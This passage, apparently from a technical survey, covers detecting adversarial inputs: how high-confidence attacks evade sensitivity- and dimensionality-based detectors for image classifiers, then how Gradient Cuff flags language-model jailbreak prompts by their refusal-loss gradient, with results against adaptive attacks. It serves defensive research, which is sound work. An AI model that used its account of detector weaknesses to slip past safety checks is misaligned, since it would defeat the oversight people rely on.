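| 2.385 | Wrong | 6 | 0.03 |

An attacker who doubles the shortest adversarial perturbation restores the input's original sensitivity exactly. Also flagging unusually low sensitivity would not help, because the attacker can stop at a normal level. Usual perturbation budgets easily allow this on ordinary networks, since they permit changes several times as long as the shortest adversarial one. An adversarially trained network would give the attacker less room because its decision boundary is farther away.

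Local intrinsic dimensionality has the same weakness. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, varied $\kappa$, the Carlini–Wagner attack setting that controls how confidently the network must misclassify the input. They trained a separate detector for each value of $\kappa$, which favours the defender. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10.

| $\kappa$ | AUC | Detection rate |
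|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| 10 | 93.9% | 65.4% |
| 20 | 83.2% | 43.2% |
| 40 | 82.9% | 40.4% |

A single detector trained on all the settings together did worse, with detection rates all below 45%. According to Lu and colleagues, Athalye and colleagues also used high-confidence examples to bypass the original detector. On MNIST, when examples were made with one high-confidence attack on another network and then transferred, about two thirds fooled both the classifier and the detector.

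Ma and colleagues found an extreme case with a different statistic, the variation in a network's predictions when random units are switched off. A detector trained on one-step attacks had an AUC of 2.65% against an attack that always took 50 steps, even if the class changed sooner. It almost always ranked clean images as more suspicious than adversarial ones, because the network's predictions were more certain for the adversarial images. These images had reached the flat regions of confident error described earlier.

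### Detecting manipulated prompts to language models

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but some manipulated prompts, called jailbreaks, get a model to answer anyway. In *Gradient Cuff*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2024) look for these prompts by their local sensitivity. Text can't change by arbitrarily small amounts, but a model converts each word or word fragment into a vector, called an embedding, and a defender who runs the model can change these vectors slightly.

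A model may refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on the next, so the method samples $N$ responses and defines the refusal loss, $f$, as the share that contain no refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". For ordinary prompts, $f$ stays close to 1 under small random changes to the embeddings. For jailbreak prompts that work, $f$ starts high but falls quickly under such changes, because the model often refuses the altered versions.

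The detector has two steps. It rejects a prompt if the model refuses more than half the time. Otherwise, it adds small random vectors to the embeddings $e$ and estimates a gradient,

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\frac{f(e + \mu u_i) - f(e)}{\mu}\,u_i,$$

where each $u_i$ is a random direction, added to every word's embedding, and $\mu$ is 0.02. (The printed formula omits the division by $P$, which doesn't matter if the threshold uses the same scale.) The detector flags the prompt if the length of $\hat g$ exceeds a threshold calibrated on harmless prompts.

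With $P = 10$ directions and 4,096 embedding dimensions, the cosine between this estimate and the true gradient is about 0.05. The estimate's direction is therefore almost useless, but the detector uses its length, which still reflects how much random changes affect the refusal rate.

The table gives average results for six kinds of jailbreak, with the threshold set for at most 5% false alarms on the calibration prompts. Llama Guard 2 is a separate model trained to recognise unsafe content.

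| Model | Detector | Jailbreak prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | First step only | 69.8% | 1.2% |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | Both steps | 88.3% | 2.2% |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | Llama Guard 2 | 76.0% | 4.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | First step only | 29.6% | 0.8% |
| Vicuna-7B | Both steps | 74.3% | 3.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | Llama Guard 2 | 77.3% | 4.0% |

These figures include refusals by the model itself, and Vicuna refused 23.3% of the jailbreak prompts without any detector. The second step clearly helps, especially for Vicuna. But if 1 prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, only about 4% of refused prompts would be jailbreaks even for LLaMA-2, which had the better result.

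Searching for phrases is a crude way to recognise a refusal, so Hu and colleagues also used Llama Guard 2 to classify the answers. By that measure, the share of jailbreak prompts that succeeded against Vicuna fell from 42.5% to 11.7%.

With $N = P = 10$, a full check takes $N(P+1) = 110$ model queries. Running them in parallel limits the delay to about 11 times the normal response time, or 2.3 times if the first step rejects the prompt. Hu and colleagues tested three attacks adapted to the detector on both models. In five of the six cases the refusal rate fell by about five percentage points or less, but in the other, on Vicuna, it fell from 69.4% to 35.6%. Because Hu and colleagues designed both the detector and the attacks, these results are an upper limit on the detector's robustness.

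Chen (2026), in *Computational Safety for Generative AI*, compared Gradient Cuff with six other defences on Vicuna, using a partly different set of jailbreaks. Gradient Cuff and Token Highlighter, which weakens the words that most affect whether the model starts to comply, offered the best balance between safety and usefulness. Some of the other defences stopped more jailbreaks but more than halved how often a judge preferred Vicuna's answers to a reference model's. Token Highlighter needed much less computation than Gradient Cuff. The test is not independent, because Chen co-authored *Gradient Cuff*, and Vicuna is a small model from 2023. How well the refusal landscape separates harmless prompts from jailbreaks in current models has yet to be tested.
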